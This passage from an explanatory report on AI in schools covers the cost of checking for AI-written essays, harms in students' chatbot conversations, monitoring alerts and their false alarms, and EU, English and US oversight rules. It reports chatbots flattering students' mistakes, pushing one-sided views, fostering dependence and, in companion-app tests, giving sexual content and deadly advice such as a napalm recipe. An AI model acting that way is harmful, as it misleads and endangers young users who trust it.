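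This is one teacher's estimate, and it doesn't show how many of the other students were innocent. Even an admission can mislead. Aformeziem describes a student at an English university who was writing in a second language and had looked up synonyms on Google. When the student said so at a misconduct hearing, the panel treated it as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. England's higher education ombudsman later partly upheld the student's complaint.

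Most other ways to monitor the writing process also take time. The table shows the estimated time for 150 essays from five classes of thirty, assuming two minutes to check a revision history, five for a conversation and three to mark a chat.

| Method | Time for 150 students | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every revision history | 5 hours | A student who types out an AI's essay by hand |
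| Supervised writing in class | One lesson per class | How well students research and revise over several days |
| A conversation with every student | 12.5 hours | A student who has carefully studied the AI's essay |
| Marking a chat with the AI from every student | 7.5 hours | A second chat that the student doesn't hand in |

Teachers can check revision histories quickly, and Education Week (2025) describes a high school that uses them to see how students interact with a document. Revision histories are better for clearing an honest student than for catching a determined cheat. Hours of small changes are good evidence that a student worked on the essay, but a student can also type out an AI's text from a phone and change a few sentences along the way.

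Supervised writing lets the teacher see most directly how students write, and it needs no detector if they have no access to AI. However, it takes time from teaching, and a student who needs a dictionary or several drafts may do worse than they would at home. A teacher could compare a short supervised piece with homework, but a difference between them would not prove that AI wrote the homework.

Oral questions reveal whether students understand what they handed in, which may matter more than who typed it. John Milliken, who commented on Aformeziem's article, thinks a five-minute discussion may be more reliable than a detector's percentage. But students who are shy, or who write English better than they speak it, may struggle to explain their own essays. Another commenter, Charles Knight, argued that universities keep take-home essays because they are cheap and that none of the proposed fixes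 work. Aformeziem conceded that every credible alternative takes more staff time per student. Neither Knight nor Aformeziem gave figures for how often these methods catch AI use or lead to false accusations.

Teachers who allow AI can collect and grade students' conversations with it. EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence* describes how Mike Kentz, who has taught middle school, high school and college, does this with a limit of about ten messages to keep the marking manageable. Students help write the criteria by comparing a strong chat with a poor one, and they reflect on their work before and after the chat. This lets the teacher see reasoning that would otherwise stay private, and perhaps signs that a student is in distress. But EdSurge reports no trial of whether students learn more, and students who know the chat is graded may write what they think the teacher wants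 to see.

A teacher can save time by questioning only some students. Talking to the 26 or so whom the detector flagged in the first example would take a little over two hours, but it would miss the six students whose AI-written essays weren't flagged. Talking to 15 students chosen at random would take 75 minutes and wouldn't single anyone out for their writing style. If the teacher drew a new random 15 for each assignment, a student who always used AI would have about a 65% chance of being questioned at least once in ten assignments.

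## Noticing harm in students' conversations with chatbots

Students who hand in a chat for a grade know that the teacher will read it. They don't hand in the conversations most likely to harm them, and many of those conversations produce no essay or worksheet for the teacher to check.

ASCD's *BFF or Bot* distinguishes AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which people use for tasks, from AI companions, which companies design to create a sense of connection. But students mix the two uses. A student can ask ChatGPT to check an equation and, a minute later, tell it about a fight with a friend.

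### Five kinds of harm

Chatbots can harm students in at least five ways, and some are much easier for a teacher to notice than others. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of harm | Example | What a teacher could notice without seeing the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | A student asks how to lose weight fast and gets a plan for an extreme diet | Skipped lunches, tiredness, a worrying remark |
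| Emotional dependence | A student talks to an AI companion until two in the morning on most nights | Exhaustion, withdrawal from friends, distress without a phone |
| Flattery that confirms mistakes | A student misreads a poem, and the chatbot calls the reading "brilliant" | The student defends the mistake and cites the chatbot |
| Slanted views | A student asks about a war and gets only one side's account | Several students make the same one-sided argument in similar words |
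| Loss of effort | A student asks for every answer without trying the problem | Strong homework but weak classwork |

Teachers can easily recognize a chatbot's dangerous advice when they read the transcript, but it is hard to detect otherwise. Common Sense Media (2025) tested the companion platforms Character.AI, Nomi and Replika and found that they easily produced sexual material and advice that could kill someone who followed it. One companion gave a recipe for napalm. The organization recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. Its tests show what these products could produce at the time, but did not measure how often teenagers encounter such content.

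Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March. Among those who had used chatbots, 17% said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of these children told a trusted adult about the latest incident. At these rates, in a class of thirty chatbot users, about five would have had such an experience and fewer than two would have told an adult. That adult might well have been a parent rather than a teacher.

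Emotional dependence develops slowly, and its outward signs have many other causes. A tired, withdrawn student may be ill, being bullied or staying up all night playing games. In the same survey, 20% of children who use AI, and 42% of those who use it daily, said it would be hard to go without it for a month. A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do.

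Using a companion is not in itself a sign of harm, though. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* says that 80% of teenage companion users spend more time with real friends than with companions, and that about two in five have applied skills they practised with a companion to their own lives. A third have felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did.

A teacher can correct a chatbot's flattery about schoolwork by checking it against the poem or the answer key, though a student who thinks the chatbot has confirmed an answer may be harder to convince. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 35% of children knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones. Flattery about a student's personal life is harder to correct. If a chatbot agrees that all of a student's friends are against them, the teacher probably never hears about it and has nothing to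 check the claim against. According to Government Technology, a report by the EDSAFE AI Alliance advises companies to remove "flirty or affectionate language" and excessive praise from their products. That would protect students without relying on a teacher to notice the flattery.

Slanted views are difficult to trace. A student who argues one side of a question may have got that view from a chatbot, a parent or a book, and changing one's mind is part of education. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a set of surveys for the CDT, found that 35% of high school students agreed that AI exposes students to extreme views they wouldn't otherwise come across. This figure measures students' opinions rather than what chatbots told them.

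The best-known experiments on AI persuasion tested adults. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side, and both their texts and their own opinions moved towards that side. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that talking to a chatbot reduced adults' belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. So AI can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. These experiments can't show whether teenagers are easier or harder to persuade than adults.

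Teachers are best placed to notice a loss of effort, because they can compare homework with work done in class. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) reports that teenagers most often use AI for schoolwork to find answers to homework problems (61%). In the Common Sense Media survey, 16% of children who use AI for homework said they have difficulty starting or finishing it without AI, as did 28% of those who use it for homework every day. But children who struggle to concentrate also use AI for schoolwork more often, so some of them would have had difficulty anyway. A teacher who sees a gap between a student's homework and classwork knows that the student needs help, even without knowing how far AI caused the problem.

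### How many students confide in chatbots

Estimates of how many young people turn to AI for emotional support vary widely. The Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of American teenagers had got emotional support from chatbots. *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) put the share who use them for mental health advice at almost one in five. The highest estimate, nearly three in five, comes from *Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by The Jed Foundation, a mental health charity.

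| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Teenagers who had got emotional support from a chatbot | 12% |
| Gotkine | Adolescents who use chatbots for mental health advice | Almost 20% |
| Common Sense Media | AI users aged 9 to 17 who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% (about 32% of all children) |
| Laird and colleagues | High school students who said that they or a friend had used AI for mental health support | 42% |
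| The Jed Foundation | Students who had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

Much of the difference comes from the questions, because Laird and colleagues asked about students and their friends together, which raises the figure a lot. If 12% of students used AI for support and each student answered for themselves and four friends, about 47% would say yes, assuming that friends' habits were unrelated. The CDT's 42% is therefore compatible with Pew's 12%, and it doesn't mean that two in five students use a chatbot as a counsellor. The same applies to the 42% who said that they or a friend had used AI as a companion, and to the 19% who said that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI.

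The Jed Foundation's question is the broadest, since a student who asks for help with an essay while stressed about the deadline might count. The 5,500 students it asked also came from schools enrolled in its own programmes. Only just over one in ten talked to AI for companionship. The foundation's July preview put the share of students using some type of AI at four in five, but NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) put it at 90% in October, so the details may still be changing.

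Young people disagree about whether these conversations help. Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* describes an earlier study in which 92% of those who had sought mental health advice from AI found it at least somewhat helpful. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports on a survey in which about half rated the support as neutral to negative, especially if they used it in place of professional care. Both results may be right, since the Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that short-term relief was common but did not consistently lead to good experiences over time.

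Students who turn to AI when distressed also report worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the Jed Foundation's research, told NPR that the data don't show whether AI contributes to the distress or distressed students seek out AI. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said early evidence suggests both may happen. A teacher who learns that a student confides in a chatbot has good reason to ask how the student is, but the chatbot isn't necessarily the cause of the problem.

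Most teachers will not learn about harm in students' conversations with chatbots. *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 63.3% of young people who used chatbots for mental health advice had not discussed this with anyone. At that rate, if six students in a class of thirty used chatbots this way, about four would have told no one. According to *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, many young people who turned to AI during mental health struggles said it felt easier than talking to the people in their lives and helped them avoid being a burden, which are also reasons not to tell a teacher.

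### Few teachers know how to respond

In the CDT's survey of teachers, only 11% had received training or guidance on what to do if a student's AI use seemed to be harming the student's well-being. More had been taught how to use AI tools effectively (29%) or how to detect AI-written work (18%). The three topics teachers most wanted training on were using AI effectively, detecting AI-written work and responding to suspected misuse.

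More students hear about rules for using AI than about using it safely. In the Common Sense Media survey, 73% of children said their school or a teacher had told them what they should and shouldn't use AI for in schoolwork, while 56% said their school had discussed how to use it safely. A student who mainly hears about AI in connection with cheating may expect to get into trouble for mentioning a chatbot at all.

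The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* advises schools to train staff to spot students who are struggling with AI misuse. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions* warns educators that a companion's seeming immediate relief can turn into dependency. Spotting these problems doesn't require much knowledge of how AI works. Teachers already refer students to a counsellor when they see signs of abuse or self-harm. They could also ask who or what the student has been talking to, without sounding accusatory.

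Some students need this attention more than others. In the CDT survey, half of the students with a formal support plan for a disability had back-and-forth conversations with AI at least once a week, compared with 30% of other students. Their teachers often meet with them individually and review the plan every year, so they have a regular chance to ask about these conversations.

### What schools can see and what they can't

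A teacher may be able to read a student's conversations with a chatbot that the school provides, but not those on the student's own phone and account. Among students who have personal conversations with AI, 31% told the CDT that they use a device, tool or software from their school for these conversations. The share whose conversations schools could see directly is at most 31% and probably lower, because that figure would include students who log in to a private ChatGPT account on a school laptop. The school might see only that they visited the site.

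The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that more than a third of American nine-year-olds have used an AI chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13.

Parents often don't notice the harm either. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports that many don't know how their teenagers use AI, and that several teenagers have died by suicide after prolonged conversations with chatbots. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to a lawsuit his parents filed against OpenAI in 2025. They said they discovered his conversations with it about suicide only after he died. OpenAI has denied responsibility. A teacher who knew that Raine used ChatGPT for homework would have had no reason to suspect that he used it for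 anything else.

Some chatbots made for schools give teachers much more access. SchoolAI and Khan Academy's Khanmigo, for example, let teachers read their students' conversations. A typical product offers three things:

- a list of students, sometimes updated during the lesson, with a short summary of what each one is discussing;
- the full transcript of each conversation;
- an alert when software classifies a message as a possible sign of self-harm, violence or another danger.

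Summaries and transcripts help only if teachers open them, and suppliers don't seem to publish figures on how often teachers do. The closest evidence is from the homework platform ASSISTments, where teachers opened the reports for only about half of the assignments they had set. Teachers may be more curious about chats than about homework results, but thirty transcripts could take as long to read as thirty essays, so in practice a teacher has to rely on summaries and alerts.

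Alerts cover only some of the harm. Software can search for messages about suicide or weapons, but a conversation in which a chatbot flatters a student's weak essay, or a student asks for twenty answers in a row, looks like ordinary tutoring. Instructing the chatbot to withhold answers would do more about the requests for answers than an alert would. Emotional dependence may show only in the pattern of use, such as long conversations every night, which a product that checks one message at a time would miss.

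### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate alert system produces mostly false alarms when dangerous conversations are rare. AI detectors have the same problem when few students cheat. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much work an alert system can create.

Suppose students in a school district have 20,000 chats with chatbots a week, and ten of them are worrying. An alert system catches 90% of the worrying chats and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it raises nine true alerts and about 200 false ones. Reading these 209 or so chats takes more than 17 hours at five minutes each, and only about one in 23 is worrying. The system also misses one worrying chat a week, and staff get no sign that they should look for it.

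The supplier can reduce the work by making the alert stricter, but the alert will then usually miss more harmful conversations. The table compares the original setting with a hypothetical stricter one.

| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying chats caught, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| False alarms | 200 | 20 |
| Reading time per week | 17 hours | 2 hours |
| Share of alerts that are worrying | 4% | 23% |
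| Worrying chats missed in a 36-week school year | 36 | 144 |

The stricter setting saves about 15 hours a week and misses 108 more worrying chats a year. A school needs to know both error rates to choose sensibly between the settings, and a supplier that advertises only how many dangers its product catches has given only one of them.

Who reads the alerts also matters. If the district split the 209 weekly alerts among 100 teachers, each would get about two a week, or ten minutes of reading. But each teacher would see a true alert only about once in eleven weeks, after some 22 false ones, and might well have stopped reading carefully by then. A counsellor who read all of them would see nine true alerts a week and get better at recognizing them, but this would take nearly half the working week. The district could have the counsellor read the alerts and then ask the student's teacher whether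 anything seems different. This would use the teacher's knowledge of the student without giving the teacher alerts to check.

### What monitoring software has found

Schools used alerts long before they bought chatbots. In the CDT surveys, 89% of teachers said their school monitors students' online activity, which can include searches, emails and screens. Only half of parents said the same of their child's school. Among teachers at schools with monitoring, 29% said it covers students' personal devices and 39% said it continues outside school hours.

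Gaggle, one of the main suppliers, scans what students write in their school accounts, and its own reviewers look at flagged items before the company alerts the school. Even after this review, school officials in Lawrence, Kansas, judged almost two thirds of the more than 1,200 incidents Gaggle reported to them in ten months to be non-issues (Associated Press, 2025, *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested — for AI surveillance false alarms*). More than 200 were false alarms about homework. In one photography class, the software wrongly flagged students' pictures as nudity and deleted them from their accounts.

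About a third of the alerts in Lawrence were therefore worth the staff's attention, a much better rate than in the invented example. But officials could judge only the alerts they received, so the figures don't show how many students in danger Gaggle missed.

GoGuardian, another large supplier, monitors activity on school devices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in *Red Flag Machine* (2023) that the pages GoGuardian flagged included college websites and counselling sites, which could help students.

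The response to an alert can do more harm than the false alarm itself. The Associated Press reported that a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee set off her school's monitoring software by making an offensive joke in an online chat with classmates. Police arrested her that morning, and her mother said she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under a state mental health law. Some of those students may have been in serious danger and others may have gone through a frightening experience for no reason, but the total doesn't show how many were in each group.

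Alerts have also helped adults reach students in time. *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* (Barry, 2024) describes a 16-year-old in Missouri who wrote to a friend on a school laptop that she planned to take an overdose. GoGuardian's software flagged the message, a school counsellor called the police, and an officer woke the girl's mother. The girl had already taken pills, and they got her to a hospital. The article also describes a midnight police visit to another family over a poem their daughter had written years before.

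The Missouri girl's case is strong evidence that an alert can help save a life. It doesn't show that monitoring lowers the number of suicides, because other students may hide their distress better once they know about the software, or avoid asking for help after a bad experience with it. RAND researchers looked for evidence of monitoring's effects in 2023 and found very little on the benefits or the risks.

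None of these outcomes depended on a teacher reading students' messages. The counsellor in Missouri received a single urgent alert and could act on it at once. A classroom teacher who gets the same alert at 11 p.m. may be asleep, so they shouldn't be the only person who can respond.

### The privacy objection

Some parents and students object that schools should not read what a child tells a chatbot about their family, health or sexuality. The CDT's surveys list being outed, or having one's sexual orientation or gender identity revealed without consent, among the common harms of activity monitoring. Stored conversations can also leak. In the same surveys, 23% of teachers said their school had suffered a large data breach in the previous school year. Parents seem to worry most about companies. *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), a summary of two polls from the advocacy group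 National Parents Union, reports that 86% of parents wanted to ban technology companies from harvesting children's data.

The usual reply is that students shouldn't expect a school chatbot to be as private as a diary, because the school provides it for learning and has a duty to keep them safe while they use it, much as it does in the corridors. If a student wrote about suicide in an essay, nobody would expect the teacher to ignore it for the sake of privacy.

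This is a good argument for responding to signs of serious danger, but a weaker one for letting every teacher browse every conversation. A school could limit alerts to threats to someone's life or safety, send them to trained staff, delete old transcripts and call the police only in emergencies. Before students type anything, the school should also tell them who can read it. These limits would have prevented much of the harm in the cases above and still allowed the counsellor in Missouri to act.

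Monitoring may also reduce what schools can see. Psychiatric News quotes researchers who think young people use AI for mental health advice partly because of its "perceived privacy". A student who discovers that adults read conversations with the school's chatbot can switch to one on a phone, which won't alert the school. Nobody seems to have measured how many students do this. If many do, a school that reads every conversation could find few signs of harm in its transcripts and know less about its students than before.

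### Keeping chatbots out of schools

Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported on 17 November that Paul Waugh, a British minister, would rather remove chatbots from schools than ask teachers to supervise them. He was responding to a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots" and to concerns about "potential harm" in schools.

The statement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the government's policy. In March, the Department for Education (2026) said it was running trials of AI tutoring and updating its safety standards for AI products. According to its *Primary Education* (2026), the department said in April that any use of AI by pupils should be "carefully considered and assessed", which is not a ban. It also plans to offer AI tutoring tools to schools. The policies are consistent only if "chatbots" means AI companions and general products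 like ChatGPT, not tutors such as LearnLM. But students type messages to an AI tutor and read its replies, just as they do with ChatGPT, so schools would need a clear definition of "chatbot".

Other officials have raised concerns about AI replacing students' own thinking, rather than about dangerous advice. Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026) reported in October that Ian Bauckham, who heads England's exams regulator, had called "outsourcing" students' thinking to AI an "assault" on human potential. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam’s science minister backs possible AI ban for younger students* (2026) reported that Vu Hai Quan supported restricting or possibly banning AI for younger students because relying on it too much could undermine independent thinking.

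Banning chatbots at school would protect students from harm by the school's own chatbots and spare teachers the work of supervising their use. That may be enough to justify a ban for young children, who hardly need a chatbot to learn to read or add. But a ban would not affect private accounts, where most of students' personal conversations with AI already take place, and it would end the only chats that the school can read. Whether it makes students safer therefore depends on how many would stop using chatbots rather than carry on at home.

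## Laws and guidance that make teachers the safeguard

Laws that allow AI in schools often require a person to oversee it, and in a classroom that person is normally the teacher. Some of the most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its oversight rules cover only "high-risk" AI systems, so they help a teacher only if the tool is in that category.

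### Which school tools count as high-risk

Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the Act's list of high-risk uses, known as Annex III. Four of them concern education:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning students to schools;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
- assessing what level of education a student should receive;
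- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets this list, but it is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The table shows some of the examples in the Commission's *Education and vocational training*.

| Tool | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
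|---|---|---|
| Program that proposes grades for tests that count towards a final evaluation | Yes | It affects students' grades |
| Learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports inform grades | Yes | Teachers use the reports when they grade |
| Software that watches for cheating during an exam | Yes | It monitors students during a test |
| Homework plagiarism checker | No | Students write homework unsupervised, and the tool does no live monitoring |
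| Learning companion for students with dyslexia or ADHD | No | It informs teaching but not grades |
| Tool that checks a teacher's exam paper for errors | Exempt | It improves work the teacher has already done |

The reason for leaving out plagiarism checkers would probably apply to AI detectors too. If so, the Act would not require anyone at a European school to oversee a detector score like the one that lowered Ailsa Ostovitz's grade. AI that only plans lessons or writes worksheets isn't on the list either.

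Adaptive tutors are harder to classify. Cognitive Tutor evaluates what students have learned and uses the result to choose their next section, which seems to match the second use on the list. But the Commission leaves the learning companion off the list because nobody uses it to set grades, even though it also personalises students' learning.

A teacher can also mark essays with a general chatbot. Under the draft guidelines, the chatbot counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude uses like marking. If the maker does exclude them, a school that adopts the chatbot for marking anyway may take on the maker's legal duties. The school might have to meet those duties without the maker's help, because under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a maker that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to hand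 over its technical documentation.

### Who owes what for a marking program

Suppose a school in the EU buys a program that proposes marks for thirty history essays, and the marks count towards final grades. The program is high-risk, so both its maker and the school have duties.

Article 14 of the Act requires the maker to design the program so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand the program's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the program. The article also names automation bias and requires the maker to enable the overseer to "remain aware" of it.

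Being aware of a bias doesn't prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly rather than only require awareness. They also argue that because the Act focuses on makers, it does too little about causes in the setting where people use the system. The maker of the marking program could put a warning above the list of marks, but it can't control a Monday deadline that leads the teacher to accept them all unread.

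The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the "deployer", the organization that uses the AI system, which here is the school. The school must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also tell students that it uses the system, monitor how the system works, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend the system if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

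Neither article gives the teacher a separate legal duty, but the teacher still has to do the checking.

| Condition | What the maker owes | What the school owes | What the teacher has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Output that a person can monitor and interpret | Logs, where it controls them | Open the essay next to the mark |
| Recognition | Information about the program's abilities and limits | A competent, trained overseer | Notice that the mark is wrong |
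| Time | Nothing specific | "Necessary support", which the Act doesn't define | Find the hours to read the essays |
| Power | A way to override the mark and stop the program | Authority to use it | Change the mark |
| Willingness | Help in staying aware of automation bias | Nothing specific beyond training and support | Overrule the program |

A court could decide that "necessary support" includes paid hours for checking. But Article 26 also protects the school's freedom to organize its own resources, so a school could argue that it alone decides the timetable.

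Students may also have a right to an explanation under the European Commission's *Article 86*, which lets a person ask the deployer what part a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so a mark that made a student repeat a year might qualify, but a spelling quiz would not. The school would probably ask the teacher for the explanation, and a teacher who had accepted the mark without checking it couldn't honestly give one.

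### Most duties start in December 2027

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to school tools yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance were late, according to the law firm Cooley.

Some tools will have even longer. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that a high-risk system already on the market by the start date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, makers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A state school that counts as a public authority could therefore use an unchanged marking program until then without meeting these duties, and a private school might be able to use one indefinitely. AI products change often, so how long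 a tool stays exempt will depend on which changes count as significant.

The EU's AI literacy duty already applies to schools that use any kind of AI, but the EU weakened it in July 2026. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU said the stricter duty had been a burden, especially for smaller enterprises. A school can now meet the duty with a course that leaves a teacher unable to spot a wrong mark. The amendments did not change Article 26, so from December 2027 the people who oversee high-risk tools will still have to be competent to do so.

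### England's standards for chatbots and exams

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out product safety standards for companies that supply AI to schools. The January 2026 version covers much of what teachers can't see when students use chatbots privately. A chatbot for students should log every prompt and reply and alert the school's safeguarding lead to signs of distress or emotional dependence, including spikes in night-time use. It should not flatter students, and by default it should hold back full solutions until they have made a genuine attempt.

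Teachers should also receive reports on how long each student uses the product, how often students ask it to do their thinking, and how personal the exchanges are. To protect privacy, the reports should not directly disclose the content of personal messages. A teacher might therefore learn that a student confides in the chatbot but not whether anything is wrong, and so have a reason to talk to the student.

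Some of these protections work even if no teacher is paying attention. When a student reaches the time limit, the session should end, and a teacher who overrides the limit has to record a reason. Sterz and colleagues worry that paperwork discourages overseers from overriding a system. Here that discouragement may be useful, because the student is safer if the teacher leaves the limit in place.

The standards are much weaker on marking. Suppliers should test their marking programs and have evidence for their claims, but the standards do not require a person to check the marks. They also do not cover the private accounts in which students have most of their personal conversations with AI.

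For formal qualifications, the rule is stricter, and Ofqual (2024), which regulates exams in England, does not allow AI to be the sole marker of students' work. Its regulations require human judgement in marking, and it was concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency in how AI awards marks. Ofqual revised the policy paper in July 2026 but said its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

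Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* applies the rule to teachers too, by including assessments for its qualifications that schools and colleges mark themselves. The rule doesn't cover ordinary homework. Such a rule would prevent Texas from scoring its state tests as it does now, since most written answers there get only a machine score.

How much the human has to do is less clear. Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who uses criteria to judge what a student has achieved. A teacher who accepts thirty AI marks without reading the essays has arguably not judged them, which would leave the AI as the sole marker. But an exam board would find it hard to detect this breach from the program's log.

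Ofqual similarly advised exam boards to treat detection tools as a source of evidence in suspected cheating cases, but not to decide a case on that evidence alone, according to Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*.

### American rules and international guidance

The US Department of Education made "humans in the loop" the first recommendation of its May 2023 report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning*, which had no legal force. The department compared good classroom AI to an electric bike, which takes some of the effort out of riding but leaves the rider in control, and contrasted this with a robot vacuum cleaner that works unattended. The bike comparison makes oversight look easier than it is, because a cyclist feels at once when the bike goes off course, while a teacher may never find out that a mark was wrong.

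Some states require school districts to write their own AI policies. Tennessee passed such a law in 2024, and Ohio gave its districts until July 2026 to adopt a policy. These laws don't ensure that teachers have time to check AI output, or even that they can understand it.

New York City's school system blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023, then dropped the block that May. The block didn't affect students' use of ChatGPT at home.

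International guidance also gives teachers a lot of responsibility. UNESCO's *AI competency framework for teachers* (2024) sets out 15 competencies, including human accountability. Governments can use it to plan training, but training won't enable even a very competent teacher to check 150 essays in an hour.

The table shows which of the five conditions each set of rules would secure if everyone followed it, and which it takes for granted.

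| Rules | Access | Recognition | Time | Power | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk tools | Secured | Partly, through training | Assumed | Secured | Assumed |
| English product standards, for students' chatbots | Secured | Partly, through alerts and reports | Partly | Partly, through limits that teachers control | Assumed |
| English ban on AI as sole marker | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Secured | Assumed |
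| Tennessee and Ohio laws on AI policies | Left to districts | Left to districts | Left to districts | Left to districts | Left to districts |

Of these rules, only the English product standards directly address the overseer's workload, and their only provision on it is that some of the reports should not add "too much burden".

### Can a human safeguard excuse a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policy documents, Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. He writes about government algorithms, such as those that help judges assess defendants, but his argument applies to schools too. Experiments show that people often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice, so they can't reliably provide the oversight that the policies require. The policies therefore remove little of the risk, yet they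 make a flawed system look acceptable because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes.

Suppose a marking program gets one essay in ten badly wrong. A head teacher would probably refuse to let it mark alone, but might buy it once the school has named a teacher to oversee it. If teachers then corrected harsh marks only as much as teachers in the Greek experiment did, about half of each error would remain. The researcher Johannes Walter complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

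Green's premise is too pessimistic for some school tasks. A tutor supervising LearnLM corrected a single wrong digit in a friendly message, and a teacher in Lowell noticed essay scores that made no sense. Both had a standard to check against. Green's argument is stronger for essays marked in a hurry and for bias that shows up only across hundreds of comments. It is a good reason not to assume that teachers can check everything AI produces, but it doesn't justify abandoning every check.

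Supporters of oversight can reply that laws can require proof that it works. Green proposes a similar requirement. Before adopting an algorithm, an institution would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively". It lists what they must be able to do but doesn't specify how many errors they must catch. Makers of educational systems also generally assess their own compliance.

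A regulator could instead ask the maker of a marking program to test whether teachers catch planted errors. The maker would give each of 50 teachers a list of 30 marks to check, three of them deliberately wrong, with only as much time as they would have at school. If the teachers corrected 90 of the 150 planted errors, schools would know that two in five such errors could reach students. The maker should also report how many correct marks the teachers changed to wrong ones.

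### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close, whether or not the valve closed. The valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation, and much of the blame fell on them. A teacher could be in a similar position if a marking program shows the marks but hides the comments that students will read. The school could blame the teacher for approving a cruel comment that the teacher never saw.

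Elish's main cases come from nuclear power and aviation, so they don't show how often schools treat teachers this way. Blaming the teacher is also sometimes fair. Ostovitz's teacher apparently chose to rely on a detector against the district's advice, and could have talked to Ostovitz before lowering her grade.

Removing the human would not necessarily help students, because a named person can explain a mark and correct it. Ofqual's chief, Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got their mark. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that he also said appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. Students can currently ask for a second human review.

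But having people in charge doesn't guarantee a fair hearing. People at Adelphi University reviewed Orion Newby's case, yet it took a court to clear his record.

A teacher can explain a disputed mark, correct it and pass the complaint on without having to take the blame. The school or the software company can take responsibility for whatever caused the problem.

### A teacher who did not choose the tool

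Suppose a school buys a marking program and tells a history teacher to use it. The teacher has 150 essays, and reading them at five minutes each would take 12.5 hours. The school allows three hours, enough for 36 essays. The teacher approves all the program's marks, and a parent complains that a strong essay got 9 out of 20.

Who is responsible depends on how the wrong mark got through:

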